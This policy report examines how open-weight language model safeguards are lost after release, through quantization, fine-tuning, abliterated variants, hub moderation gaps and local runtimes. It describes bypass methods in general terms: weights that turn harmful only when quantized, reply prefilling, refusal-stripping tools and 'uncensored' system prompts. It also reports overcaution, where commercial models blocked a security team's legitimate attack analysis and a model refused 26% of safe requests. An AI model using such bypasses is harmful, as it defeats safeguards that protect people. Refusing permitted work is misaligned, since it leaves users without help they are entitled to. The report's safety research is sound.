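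Even compression to 8 bits changes a model's replies. In Kaya's tests, only 7% to 35% of the 8-bit copies' replies matched the original's word for word, and 3% to 10% of prompts had replies that switched between harmful and harmless. The switches in each direction roughly cancelled out, so the overall rate of harmful replies stayed about the same. A publisher's refusal rate may therefore be a reasonable guide to how an 8-bit copy behaves overall, but not to how it will respond to a given request.

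Easier checks aren't enough to show whether a copy's safety behavior has changed. One common check measures the probability the copy assigns to the original's replies to harmless prompts. Kaya made a version of Llama 3.2 3B with half the normal rounding error, and it passed that check almost perfectly but complied with jailbreaks 5.8 percentage points less often.

Researchers have also shown that an attacker can prepare weights that behave well at full precision but badly once someone quantizes them. Tests of the original model would then miss the problem, and someone who quantized and shared the model in good faith would spread it.

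A publisher could reduce the uncertainty by testing common quantized formats before release. Tse and colleagues recommend that publishers test their safeguards against changes that include quantization. Such tests would show how a model tends to respond to compression, but they can't guarantee the safety of a file that someone else later makes with different settings.

### Safeguards lost by accident

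Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the new data is harmless, as Tse and colleagues report for common datasets. Someone who fine-tunes a model to answer tax questions may therefore publish one that also refuses fewer harmful requests, and would have no obvious reason to check.

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) separates the effect of new content from the effect of the training process. The researchers repeated each training run with five random starting points. When they trained models on text the models had generated themselves, safety improved slightly, then fell a little below its original level. Training on new material did much more damage. This suggests that the content or format of the new data matters more than the training process, so a technically careful fine-tune can still make a model less safe.

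These losses can persist as other people modify the model. Another uploader may merge the tax model with a second one, and a quantizer may then compress the result. Each could do their step correctly and still pass on a weakness that nobody in the chain has measured.

### Variants made to comply

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) describes a search of Hugging Face for models that people had modified to remove refusals and labeled with terms such as "uncensored" and "abliterated". By September 2025 the search had found 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts, with 43.1 million recorded downloads. New variants appeared fastest in the second half of 2024. Growth slowed in 2025, possibly because fewer major new models came out.

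Hugging Face hosted more than 2 million models at the time, and one ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million downloads. Unrestricted variants are therefore a small part of the hub, though still a large number of files. The count is approximate because the search terms included "roleplay", which probably brought in some models with intact safeguards, and the search would have missed variants with none of those labels.

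At least 53.5% of the repositories contained GGUF files, which suit home computers, but the repositories identified as quantized had only 10.1% of the recorded downloads. The study identified them from labels and did not inspect the files, so the true share could be quite different. People can also make many smaller copies from one full-size download.

The top 20 accounts had 85.8% of downloads. mradermacher alone had 21.5%, from 1,593 repositories. It appears to be a single contributor who converts models in bulk. bartowski was another high-volume account. So the person who removes a model's safeguards is often not the one who distributes the popular copy, and a quantizer may treat an unrestricted variant as just another model to convert.

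Some people who want these variants intend harm, but others may be frustrated when ordinary models refuse safe requests. In one of Kaya's tests, the original Qwen2.5-3B wholly or partly refused 26% of safe requests.

### What else gets left behind

The publisher's documents, like the recommended system prompt, reach the new repository only if somebody copies them. A model card, the page that describes a model's purpose, limits and known risks, may be reduced to a list of file sizes. A licence may require people who make new versions to pass on its terms, but the file works just as well without them. Among the popular models in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, those with no documented licence accounted for 31.2% of downloads in 2025, up from 17.3% in 2022 and earlier. That figure covers originals as well as derivatives.

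Other people's copies of a model may also lack the publisher's access controls. Some publishers use a gated download, a hub setting that requires users to accept terms or get approval before downloading the files. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* notes that other people's copies on the hub do not necessarily require a login, even when the original does.

Besides the chat template, a GGUF file should record how to split text into tokens. In 2024 llama.cpp's developers found that files converted before a fix lacked this information, which would usually cause text to be split wrongly. Two years later, 26 of the 305 Ollama files that Patodiya tested still lacked it. Twelve of them, all copies of one small programming model, performed badly. The other 14 worked, so Patodiya does not blame the missing field for the failures.

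A copy that loses the link to its parent model is also harder to find when the publisher discovers a flaw. Most popular quantizers keep that link. For 148 of the 198 repositories in Liu and Tsai's sample, an outsider could still obtain the original weights and any calibration data. Only 19 of the model cards named the llama.cpp release used to make the file.

### How makers see their responsibility

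Few researchers have asked people who quantize models what they think they owe users. The closest evidence comes from *Policy or Community?*, for which Kang, Lin and Hwang (2026) interviewed 19 people in the United States who fine-tune image-generation models and share them online. Seventeen had other full-time jobs and made models as a hobby.

Twelve agreed that platforms must ban models capable of serious harm, and that creators share responsibility for keeping a platform safe. Seven objected to strict rules, mainly because they could not be sure their own models were safe. They had built on models whose training they could not inspect, and they could not see what users did afterwards. One creator accepted responsibility for making a model "in a safe and ethical way" but thought users should be responsible for how they used it. Another had found people making pornography with his model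 against his wishes.

The creators' safety checks were informal. Some tried a list of forbidden words or tested other people's models before building on them, and many asked friends on the chat platform Discord for feedback. Community rules influenced them more than platform policies did, but those rules mostly protected members from having their work copied without credit. Creators typically documented what users could do with a model and whom to credit, but said less about how they had trained it.

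These attitudes may not carry over completely to quantizers, who may not share image makers' concern for originality and style. Quantizers probably do share the uncertainty about inherited flaws. Like image makers, they start with a model that someone else trained and can't track what happens to it after uploading.

### What a quantizer could reasonably do

A basic test of whether a file works takes little computing time. Patodiya's screen takes about 30 seconds per file on a high-end graphics card. If each of mradermacher's 1,593 unrestricted repositories held six formats, screening every file would take about 80 hours of computing. *Saying, Not Knowing* recommends an even simpler check, asking the model about 100 common words, to catch copies that are completely broken.

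Testing refusals takes longer. Kaya's main test used 562 requests with replies of up to 128 tokens. At the speeds llama.cpp's developers measured for Llama 3.1 8B, generating that much text would take about 17 minutes on a 4-bit copy and 41 minutes on the original. The tester has to run the original only once. Judging the answers is harder. Kaya's judge model classed 21.1% of Qwen2.5-3B's replies as harmful, compared with 38.3% under human labelling. Much of that gap came from replies cut off by the length limit. Kaya labelled 800 replies by hand, which is a lot to ask of a volunteer who uploads new models every day.

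A maker who can't run these tests can still choose a safer format. Kaya recommends 8-bit files where memory allows, though they are nearly twice the size of 4-bit files. For very small files, Patodiya recommends adding an importance matrix and withholding any copy that still fails.

Carrying the documentation forward takes even less work. A quantizer usually has one parent model, so copying its card, licence, template and recommended prompt takes a few minutes, and a script could do most of it. This is harder for merged models. One creator whom Kang and colleagues interviewed said that popular image models combine so many others that none is really original.

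A signature on the finished file does not prove that it is a faithful copy, so Liu and Tsai propose that whoever quantizes the model also sign a list of everything used to make the file: the original weights, the settings for each part of the model, the calibration data, the template and the software environment. Anyone could then repeat the process and compare the results. One compiler setting made the output identical across all the machines they tested and worsened the model's predictions by only 0.06%, but llama.cpp does not use it by default.

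Such a record would expose a quantizer who secretly altered a model, but not a flaw in the original weights. It also would not show whether the model works well, since Patodiya's five copies were exact but useless. A model's behaviour therefore needs to be checked separately from its provenance.

These practices are mostly voluntary at present. A publisher can require them in its licence, and a hub can require them for hosting, but many quantizers are individuals working under pseudonyms. Under EU guidance, whether a modifier takes on a provider's duties depends largely on how much computing the modification used, and quantization uses very little. Because a few accounts supply so many of the downloads, persuading the people who run them might achieve more than a general rule that nobody enforces.

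Ollama could screen the files in its own library without anyone else's agreement. When Patodiya downloaded the five rebuilt failures again in October 2026, two months after first testing them, Ollama was still offering the same files.

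## What can model hubs refuse, label or remove?

Only the uploader and the hub can take a model off the page where people would look for it. The hub can also leave the model up but make it harder to find or download. Neither step affects the copies people already have.

Gorwa and Veale (2023), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, treat hubs as a new kind of platform for user-generated content and explain why models are harder to moderate than posts or pictures. A model resembles content in that it can reproduce things from its training data, but it is also a tool, and the harm depends on what somebody later does with it. A moderator can look at a photograph and see what it shows, whereas hub staff who open a model's repository see a name, a description and several gigabytes of numbers.

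Model hubs also have far more repositories to check than they used to. Hugging Face had just over 300,000 models in August 2023. By July 2026 it had more than 2.9 million, according to *Unmoderated by Design*, an audit for the watchdog AI Forensics (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026).

### What Hugging Face can do under its own rules

Hugging Face's rules for models date from June 2023. An earlier policy covered comments and discussions but only invited public debate about models. The current policy is dated 10 April 2025, more than a year before GLM-5.3 came out. *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a record from ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, shows no change between May and October 2026.

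The policy bans unlawful content, any sexual content involving minors, and sexual content created without the explicit consent of the people it shows. It also bans content designed to disrupt computer systems or gain unauthorised access to them. Before uploading a model, users must take "appropriate steps" to reduce the risk that it could generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material, though ConductAtlas classes this as a duty on Australian users. The company can also act against content outside the listed categories when new risks from machine learning appear, but ConductAtlas finds no criteria or procedure for doing so.

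Anyone can publish a model without human approval, so most enforcement happens after upload. Hugging Face scans files automatically, but mainly to catch those that attack the downloader's own computer. *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, an older report, found that the hub usually flagged suspicious files but left them up for people to download at their own risk.

Scanning can also miss malware. On 7 May 2026 a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter appeared, with a description copied word for word from a genuine OpenAI release. A script inside it installed information-stealing software on Windows machines. Hive Security (2026) reports that the repository reached the top of the hub's trending list within 18 hours and recorded more than 244,000 downloads. Even a perfect malware scanner would pass an ordinary unrestricted variant of a model, because the variant doesn't harm the computer it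 runs on.

Labels are the mildest measure. A repository tagged "not-for-all-audiences" shows visitors a warning, which they can dismiss with one click and which Hugging Face users can turn off permanently in their settings. The company can also lower a model's position in search results and lists, a step listed in its policy as "Unranking the Content", according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face may unrank Content* (2026). Outsiders cannot easily tell when it does this.

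In more serious cases, Hugging Face can disable a repository or suspend the uploader's account, and the uploader can complain. Users can report a repository from a menu on its page. A report opens a public discussion, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*. That makes decisions easier to follow, but it may discourage people from reporting a model that makes sexual images of them.

### Gated downloads in practice

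On Hugging Face, the uploader decides whether to gate a repository. Users who accept the terms of a gated repository share contact details from their accounts with the uploader, who then has stronger evidence that they agreed.

Gorwa and Veale doubt that asking users for contact details before they download a model prevents much abuse. When they wrote, Hugging Face did not verify the details, and they suggested that such a gate could amount to "friction theatre". Meta set a stricter gate for Llama 2 by supplying a list of approved email addresses, and the hub released the files only to people on it. But a gate protects a model only until someone with access shares the files. Meta had restricted its first LLaMA model to researchers, and the model soon appeared on BitTorrent, where users download files from each other's computers.

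Some makers of unrestricted variants now use gates too. An account called Audnai offers a version of GLM-5.3 with the refusals removed and requires users to accept conditions first. The gate may help Audnai show that users accepted those conditions, but Audnai, which set them, also removed the model's safeguards.

### Other hubs' rules

Civitai specialises in image models and shows sample pictures beside each one, so it has to moderate pictures as well as model files. By late 2023 it was sending every uploaded image to an Amazon classifier. It also promised that a human would check new images from any model marked as representing a real person or a minor. Gorwa and Veale point out that uploaders marked the models themselves, and that anyone making abusive models had good reason not to mark them. Civitai has since stopped allowing models of real people.

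GitHub mainly hosts software, but people also use it to share models. It bans projects designed for using AI to make sexual images of people without their consent, and projects that "encourage, promote, support, or suggest in any way" that use. GitHub's *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* lists a project's configuration and marketing among the things staff consider, so they can look beyond the project's stated purpose.

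Ollama's library includes models that users publish under their own names, and some of these are unrestricted. For example, the description of huihui-ai's *Huihui-GLM-4.7-abliterated-GGUF*, an unrestricted copy of an earlier Z.AI model, gives a one-line command for downloading it from Ollama.

There is much less public evidence about what ModelScope, Alibaba's hub in China, refuses or removes. Tse and colleagues note that the Chinese standards body TC260 wants model developers and open-source communities to work together on stronger rules, including clear definitions of prohibited uses.

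### What Hugging Face has removed

Hugging Face made its first well-known removal before it had a policy to apply. In 2022 the researcher and YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained a language model on posts from a notoriously hateful forum on the website 4chan. He let it post there more than 30,000 times and uploaded it to the hub as GPT-4chan. Three days later Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the model could stay if Kilcher added warnings and turned off the features that let visitors try or deploy it with a click. Staff then decided to block access completely. They had considered limiting access to researchers but "couldn't identify a licensing / gating mechanism" that would ensure this.

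In 2022 and 2023 Hugging Face removed models that imitated the singing voice of China's leader, Xi Jinping. Staff relied on the licence of the underlying software, which prohibited "religious and political activities". 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* found that similar models of Joe Biden were still up. A co-founder had also cited Hugging Face's own rule against impersonating people without consent, which would apply equally to Biden. In 2021 GitHub had received a request under Chinese law to remove similar Xi models, and left many of them available in Europe.

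These cases involved disputed political speech, but the sexual deepfakes that reporters found in 2025 clearly broke the rules. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* described dozens of models, many with explicit filenames, for making pornographic images of female celebrities. Hugging Face removed some of the models that Transformer and 404 Media had identified.

Transformer's June 2026 follow-up, *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*, reports that a single user had more than a dozen tools for making nude images of political figures, including sitting members of Congress and a top American judge. The tools were LoRAs, small add-on files that adjust an image model, and their filenames showed that they were for a model people mainly use for pornography. None had an age check, although the site's minimum age is 13,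 according to *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety. Most of the accounts from the 2025 investigation still existed, but Hugging Face had removed some or all of their content.

This looks like a failure to search. Gorwa and Veale had suggested in 2023 that hubs scan model descriptions for keywords, build classifiers to flag suspicious repositories and hire staff to look for them. A keyword search would miss uploaders who use coded names, as some on Civitai did, but it should catch a file that names both a politician and a pornographic model.

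### Where the hub also runs the model

Hugging Face has more control over its Spaces, which are small web applications that let visitors use a model in the browser. Many of these run on the company's own computers, so a filter could check each request before the model answers it.

Bouchaud and Semenzin collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces in each of 14 categories and had a language model read their code. Only 3% of the Spaces that produced images or video showed any moderation of the output, and none checked the user's request or picture. The researchers then asked the models behind nine leading image-editing Spaces to undress an AI-generated woman. Seven did so after a single short prompt that made no attempt to bypass safeguards.

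The team also set up its own image-editing Spaces, without sexual branding, which recorded requests and returned an error message instead of a picture. In a week they received 1,081 different requests, of which 73% were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% were to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in the uploaded picture, and 6.7% targeted a minor. A model classified the requests and the researchers checked only some of them, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but misclassification is unlikely to account for most of the total.

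Senator Margaret Hassan, the ranking member of the US Congress' Joint Economic Committee, cited the findings in a July letter to the company (2026). According to her letter, Hugging Face had acknowledged a "gap" in developers' use of safeguards but had said it could not technically filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform. Hassan asked whether the company had tried to do so. A few of the audited Spaces did check their images with a free safety filter for the image generator Stable Diffusion, so scanning outputs works for a single application. Doing this across 1.5 million Spaces of many kinds would be harder, though the company could start with the popular image editors.

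For models that people download and run at home, the hub has to decide what to do from the repository alone.

### One GLM-5.3 variant removed, others left up

In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic", according to Stokel-Walker's investigation for Transformer, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026). The 2025 academic search found more, but it used broader search terms, so the lower figure does not mean the number fell.

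In early October Hugging Face removed one of these models, a version of GLM-5.3 that Audnai had uploaded with the words "abliterated for offensive cyber" in its name. Hugging Face left Audnai's account open and did not remove its other GLM-5.3 variant, which is gated. That variant has the same name without the phrase about offensive cyber, and Audnai says it refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. Audnai also offers an unrestricted version of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model whose hacking ability Moonshot had tried to limit.

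If Hugging Face had removed the model only because of how it was advertised, it should have removed others too. An account called dealignai describes its own GLM-5.3 variant as "built for offensive cybersecurity" and says it has tested the model by generating working ransomware and keyloggers (programs that secretly record what someone types). That model was still available when Stokel-Walker reported in November. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and not the others.

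### Why "designed for attacks" is a hard rule to apply

Gorwa and Veale describe three grounds on which a hub could judge a model: what its maker intends, how people have actually used it, and what it could be used for. They compare these to legal rules based on intent, knowledge and strict liability (responsibility regardless of fault).

Intended use is the easiest to judge, because the hub can read the model's name and description. Hugging Face's ban on content "designed" for attacks is a test of intended use. It clearly covers a model advertised for hacking, but not one advertised only as never refusing. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops Heretic, a popular tool for removing refusals, says the process "turns a model into an answering machine". The resulting model will help with a ransomware attack, a crime novel or a medical question that an ordinary model declines. A maker can also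 pass the test by deleting a few words from the description.

Hugging Face does not seem to consider removing a model's refusals a violation in itself, since its guide for Ollama users uses an abliterated model as an example.

Judging models by their actual use would be fairer to makers, but a hub rarely learns about that use when a model runs on a private computer. GitHub has more information about use. In 2021 it removed code that demonstrated an attack on Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email server. Security researchers objected because publishing such code is normal practice once a fix exists. GitHub then settled on a narrower rule, aimed mainly at people who use its servers to deliver malware during an attack. GitHub's *Active Malware or Exploits* says the company assumes good intentions and restricts dual-use material only in rare cases of very widespread abuse. GitHub can see downloads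 from its own servers during an attack, while a model hub sees only one download, possibly months earlier, and nothing the model does afterwards.

A rule against hosting models that could be used for harm would cover every unrestricted variant of a capable model. Anthropic's researchers removed GLM-5.3's safety restrictions and found that it then complied with every harmful request in one set of tests. But simple techniques also got past the original model's safeguards, so a hub that applied the rule consistently would have to consider removing Z.AI's own release. It might also have to remove tools that security teams use every day.

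Andrew Arditi, whose work in 2024 helped make abliteration possible, says he feels "a bit torn". According to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), he would like researchers to look for a way to let people customise a model without removing nearly all its restrictions. That would give hubs a better alternative to offer, but they would still have to decide what to do with the thousands of variants they already host.

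### The case for hosting unrestricted models

Weidmann says most of the demand comes from legitimate research. He has a stake in this claim, and nobody has good figures on how people use these models at home, but the need he describes is real. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, worries about mass distribution but accepts that unrestricted models help professionals investigate vulnerabilities.

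Hugging Face itself encountered false refusals in July 2026, when an autonomous AI agent system broke into its infrastructure. *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026) explains that the security team first tried to analyse the attack by submitting large amounts of real attack data to leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work. According to The Stack, a technology news site, the team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers to examine more than 17,000 log entries.

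These accounts are strong evidence for keeping capable open-weight models available to defenders. They are weaker evidence for hosting unrestricted variants, because they describe GLM-5.2 itself, not an abliterated copy. The filters around a hosted service seem to have been a large part of the problem, and running the model locally avoided them.

If a hub removed model variants that have had their refusals stripped out, it would inconvenience ordinary users more than researchers. Researchers who study how refusals work need the weights, but many of them can remove the refusals themselves. A professional security team can do the same with Heretic or a similar tool. Ordinary users whose harmless requests keep getting refused depend most on ready-made variants.

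### The case against mass distribution

Woodward does not dispute that a determined criminal can also remove a model's safeguards, but he objects to hubs offering everyone models with the safeguards already removed, which he calls "a natural magnet for the bad guys". In 何's summary, Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, argues that the benefits of these models do not outweigh the risks, and that nobody can control a model once it has been released.

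*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of the role of unrestricted models in cybercrime, cites earlier research showing that criminals increasingly run malicious services on these models. The study found them hard to pick out on a site as large as Hugging Face. Finding them required tracing which models people had fine-tuned, merged or compressed from others. A hub could use the same method to find variants that their makers haven't labelled, and it already has much of the information.

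The effect of a ready-made variant depends partly on the model's size. Tse and colleagues point out that the largest open-weight models need so much computing power to run or retrain that the danger of misuse comes mainly from well-resourced groups. The unrestricted GLM-4.7 in Ollama's library has 358 billion parameters and would take up about 90 GB even at 2 bits per weight. Anyone who can run it can probably also remove its refusals or pay somebody to do it. Small models fit on a laptop, and their users may not know how to modify them. For those users, a download replaces a skill they lack, though a small model also offers less help with a serious attack.

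Image models need even less skill and equipment. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted almost 35,000 downloadable models for making deepfakes of specific people, most of them on Civitai. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. The targets included Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers, so a hub that protects only celebrities misses many of the people at risk.

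### Pressure from payment companies

Civitai hosted these models for years. From 2023 it banned sexual images of real people, but it also let users offer "bounties" for models, including models of specific real people. Reporters repeatedly criticised the site, but it kept attracting users and investment.

Civitai changed its policy on models of real people in May 2025, under pressure from payment processors. It deleted at least 50,000 of these models, according to a spreadsheet that University of Zurich researchers Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic gave to the reporter of 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. No known removal by Hugging Face is nearly as large.

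Two years earlier, Gorwa and Veale had predicted that when a hub would not moderate, campaigners and governments would turn to the companies it relied on, such as payment processors. Civitai was vulnerable to this pressure because it charged users for extra features and for training models. Hugging Face sells computing and hosting to developers and businesses, so it is probably less exposed to worries about customers who want sexual images. But it answers to other companies, including its new owner, Nvidia.

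Payment companies can act quickly and across borders, but they act in their own commercial interests, and a hub that fears losing its income may remove more than it needs to. Users who made harmless fan art of actors lost their models along with everyone else. The pressure on Civitai also did not apply to the other places where people could post the files.

### Where removed models go

More than 5,000 of the models that Civitai deleted, about a tenth of them, turned up on Hugging Face. The share that survived must be higher, since 404 Media counted only one hub and nobody can count private copies. When Civitai tightened its rules in 2023, one user wrote that he had spent an hour downloading all the celebrity models he had liked, in case they disappeared.

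A copy on another hub can be less useful, though. Civitai let people browse models by the images they generated, and users had complained that Hugging Face did not. 404 Media's reporter found the copies using the researchers' spreadsheet of deleted models, which someone casually looking for a model of a classmate or colleague would not have. This suggests that the removal made many models harder to find even when the files survived, but neither 404 Media nor the Zurich researchers is known to have compared downloads or abuse before and after.

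In 2019, GitHub removed copies of DeepNude, a program that turned photographs of clothed women into nudes, after the original developer had withdrawn it. Several copies were on GitHub in late 2023, either because people had uploaded them again or because GitHub had never removed them. GitHub had a clear rule and had enforced it publicly, but apparently did not keep looking for copies.

People can also share models where no hub can see them. Of the 19 image-model creators whom Kang and colleagues interviewed, 12 shared models through private Discord groups, and six of them shared models nowhere else. The researchers recruited partly through Discord, so the proportions are probably lower among creators in general. Private groups limit a model's audience, but they also leave no public page where a victim or reporter might find it.

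Files shared through BitTorrent and similar systems are harder still to remove, because no single company holds them. Shoggoth, a model-sharing service that appeared in 2023, was designed to make moderation impossible. Such systems work well for a famous model that many people want to keep available, but an obscure variant may vanish when the few people sharing it switch off their computers. A small file such as a LoRA is easy to upload again, while somebody has to pay to store and send a language model of 90 GB or more. Some unofficial websites copy Hugging Face's pages, including the one for huihui-ai's model, but a copied page is of little use if its download command still points to the original hub.

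The effect of being easy to find is clearer. The fake OpenAI repository got its 244,000 downloads while climbing the trending list, although some may have been automated. Bouchaud and Semenzin's Spaces drew more than a thousand requests in a week without advertising. A model that a hub left up but removed from its rankings and recommendations would probably lose many casual users, while researchers with a direct link could still get it. Hugging Face can already do this and could report how downloads changed.

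Hugging Face could also act against accounts instead of single files. Because a small number of accounts supply most downloads of unrestricted variants, suspending a few of them would affect far more downloads than removing one of Audnai's models. But some of the largest accounts belong to bulk converters, who also supply many ordinary quantized models. Asking them to stop converting models that break the rules would do less damage than banning their accounts, provided Hugging Face first identified those models.

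## What do local runtimes check before they run a model?

Every local model needs a runtime to produce answers, whichever uploader or hub supplied the file, so runtimes are an obvious place for a safety check. llama.cpp and Ollama check that a file will load and run, but their main documentation doesn't describe any check on the model's purpose or output. LM Studio, a desktop program that uses llama.cpp as one of its engines, works in much the same way.

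### From download to answer

llama.cpp has no list of acceptable or banned models. When a user gives it the name of a Hugging Face repository, it fetches the Q4_K_M copy unless the user names another format. If there is no Q4_K_M copy, it takes the first file in the repository, according to its server guide. A gated download can still stop people without approval, because Hugging Face withholds the file until llama.cpp sends an access token from an approved account.

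llama.cpp does only light checks on the model file itself. Its download code from February 2026 saves a label that the server attaches to each version of a file, then confirms that the finished download opens as a GGUF. It does not calculate a hash, a short fingerprint of the file's contents, to compare with a published one. llama.cpp's *Security Policy* tells people who can't run a model in isolation to make that comparison themselves. llama.cpp can also check the weights for invalid values, but this option is off by default.

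Ollama checks the hash of each file it downloads. This catches a damaged download, but an abliterated model passes because its hash matches the one the uploader published.

If the version label shows that the file at that address has changed since the user last ran the command, llama.cpp deletes its old copy and downloads the new one. A quantizer who repairs a bad file can therefore get the fix to people who load the model this way, which is the closest thing to a recall for models run locally. The same mechanism could also deliver a worse file, and it doesn't update the file for users who load the model from disk or work in offline mode.

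The runtime then reads the metadata. By default, llama.cpp uses the chat template in it, but the user can replace the template. A template is a small program, so running one written by a stranger is risky. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-392* (2026) describes a flaw in llama-cpp-python, a library that lets Python programs use llama.cpp. The flaw could allow code in a model's metadata to run on the user's computer. It dates from 2024 and has a severity score of 9.6 out of 10.

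An application can also skip the template. llama.cpp's server has a chat route that applies the template and a completion route that passes text to the model without it. A sample request near the start of the server guide uses the completion route. A developer who copied that example for a chat application would lose any safety instructions in the template, as well as the markers used in the model's training.

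None of the three programs adds its own safety prompt. llama.cpp's server options include no setting for a system prompt, so the application has to send one unless the template contains one. Ollama lets whoever packages a model include a system prompt, and LM Studio lets the user type one in.

Some generation defaults also affect safety. By default, llama.cpp lets an application write the opening words of the model's reply. Kaya used the same technique to get Qwen2.5-3B to produce harmful content. A hosted service can reject such requests, but llama.cpp accepts them from any application that can reach it.

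llama.cpp and Ollama both store the conversation cache at 16 bits by default, and neither documents an option below about 4 bits. These settings avoid the 2-bit precision at which refusals collapsed in the cache compression study described earlier. Ollama's documentation discusses cache precision only in terms of memory and answer quality, so any protection for refusals is probably accidental.

llama.cpp can already restrict what a model writes. An application can require valid JSON, a structured data format, or forbid particular tokens. These controls act on the form of an answer, whereas a safety filter has to judge its meaning, usually with a second model. The server options include no such filter.

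llama.cpp's own web interface requires the user's approval before each connected tool runs, according to *User prompt injection (CSRF) of the llama-server's Web UI (llama.cpp)* (Corona, 2026). LM Studio also shows a confirmation box before a tool runs. Both checks depend on the user reading the request, and neither covers an outside application that connects to the server and runs tools itself.

### Faults between components

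Georgi Gerganov, who created llama.cpp, explained in March 2026 why people struggle to find local models that work well with coding agents. Willison quotes him describing "a long chain of components" between the user's request and the result, which are fragile and developed by different parties. He thought that what people observe is very probably "still broken in some subtle way along that chain". He mainly blamed the agent software, the chat templates and the way programs construct prompts, but said the runtime sometimes has bugs too.

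Gerganov was talking about quality, but the same faults can remove a safeguard. The user who found that the hub had replaced Gemma 4's template was investigating because models were behaving oddly. If the lost text had been an instruction about medical emergencies, the model would still have answered ordinary questions normally, and the user would have had no reason to look. Even a user who noticed a missing safeguard would probably blame the model, and the publisher might be unable to reproduce the fault with its own files.

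No project is responsible for testing the whole route. llama.cpp's security policy covers its core code and most of its server, but not the web interface, experimental features or connections to outside tools. In January 2026, the developers narrowed their definition of a vulnerability (ngxson, 2026). The policy says there is no reliable way to detect malicious models. It advises people to run untrusted models in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage a program can do.

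Those limits are understandable for a project whose policy describes its maintainers as volunteers working on a "reasonable-effort basis". They already have trouble keeping their own code secure. *Breaking Local AI Runtimes*, by the security company Cyera, reports ten vulnerabilities in llama.cpp. Five were still unpatched on 1 June 2026, including two serious flaws in the server. Cyera published its own patches for all five.

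### What exposed servers show about defaults

llama.cpp and Ollama both listen at 127.0.0.1 by default, so only programs on the same computer can reach them. Opening Ollama to other machines takes one change to an address setting. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* shows how many people have made that change, deliberately or not. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, worked with the internet-scanning company Censys to search for reachable Ollama servers over 293 days. They recorded 7.23 million observations of 175,108 hosts in 130 countries. China had the largest share, at a little over 30%, according to The Hacker News (2026).

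The total is a poor guide to how many servers were open at any one time, because more than a third of the hosts appeared only once. About 23,000 hosts appeared in more than 100 observations and produced nearly 76% of all the activity the scan recorded. Home internet addresses often change, so the scan may also have counted some machines more than once. Nobody has a good figure for how many people run Ollama, so the scan can't be used to estimate what proportion of them expose it.

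The SentinelLABS scan shows how little protection remains once someone has changed the address. It describes computers that strangers can use without logging in, at the owner's expense, to write spam or phishing messages. The scan measured exposure, not abuse, but an attacker would need no special skill to use such a server.

llama.cpp's server can require an API key, which works like a password, but the default is to have none. The sample command in its guide for Docker, a tool for running software in containers, sets the server to accept connections from other machines and includes no key. Application makers can pass the problem on as well. Adobe's *Ollama- LLM configuration field reference* (2026) explains that its connection to Ollama uses no key and leaves authentication to the user's computer and network. A runtime could refuse to listen on a public address until the user sets a key.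 People who use it only on their own computer would never notice the difference.

SentinelLABS is most worried about servers whose models can call tools, which made up more than 48% of hosts. Ollama reports whether a model can produce tool requests, but a separate application has to carry them out. A stranger could therefore not necessarily run code on all of those hosts, though some will have connected applications that make this possible.

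The scan also found at least 201 hosts, about 0.1% of the total, with standard "uncensored" system prompts that told the model to ignore its safeguards. The true number of unrestricted hosts must be higher, because the researchers could read only the prompts that servers disclosed, and an abliterated model does not need such a prompt.

Finding the person responsible is often difficult. SentinelLABS could not classify 16% to 19% of the hosts by network type, depending on the method. A cloud company can shut down a customer's server, but a security team that finds an open one in somebody's home usually has no authority over it. SentinelLABS describes a "governance inversion" in which accountability spreads across thousands of homes and small servers, while nearly everyone depends on a few model families released by a few labs. Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 were the three most common families however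 the researchers counted.

The labs cannot change the models already on people's computers, but Ollama can change its defaults in its next release, at least for people who install the update.

### Runtimes supplied with the operating system

Apple, Google and Microsoft each let apps use a language model that runs on the user's device. The app sends a prompt through the company's interface and gets text back. The company can filter the prompt before it reaches the model and the text before it reaches the app. The table describes the versions that the companies offered in 2025.

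| System | Model | Checked by default | What the app developer can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's Foundation Models framework | Apple's own on-device model | Prompts and replies | Can select a permissive mode that skips the checks on plain-text replies, though the model may still refuse |
| Google's on-device interfaces for Android | Gemini Nano | Prompts and replies | Google sets the checks |
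| Microsoft's Windows AI interfaces | Phi Silica | Prompts and replies | Can adjust thresholds for hateful, sexual, violent and self-harm content, but the most severe content stays blocked |

Apple meant its permissive mode for apps that work on text the user already has, such as one that summarises a news story about a murder. The mode suggests that even a company with full control over its model could not find one setting to suit every app. Apple and Google also attach acceptable-use terms, and both can remove from their app stores a developer who breaks those terms.

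These systems run the model on the user's device but keep much of the control that a hosted service has. The same company chooses the model, writes the runtime and sends out updates, so it can test the parts together and tighten a filter later without having to read anyone's prompts.

But the filters cover only the company's own model. Someone whose request Apple's framework blocks can install Ollama on the same Mac and send it to an abliterated model. Windows users can do the same. The operating system's filter applies to a downloaded open-weight model only if an application deliberately sends text through it.

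### The case for filters in runtimes

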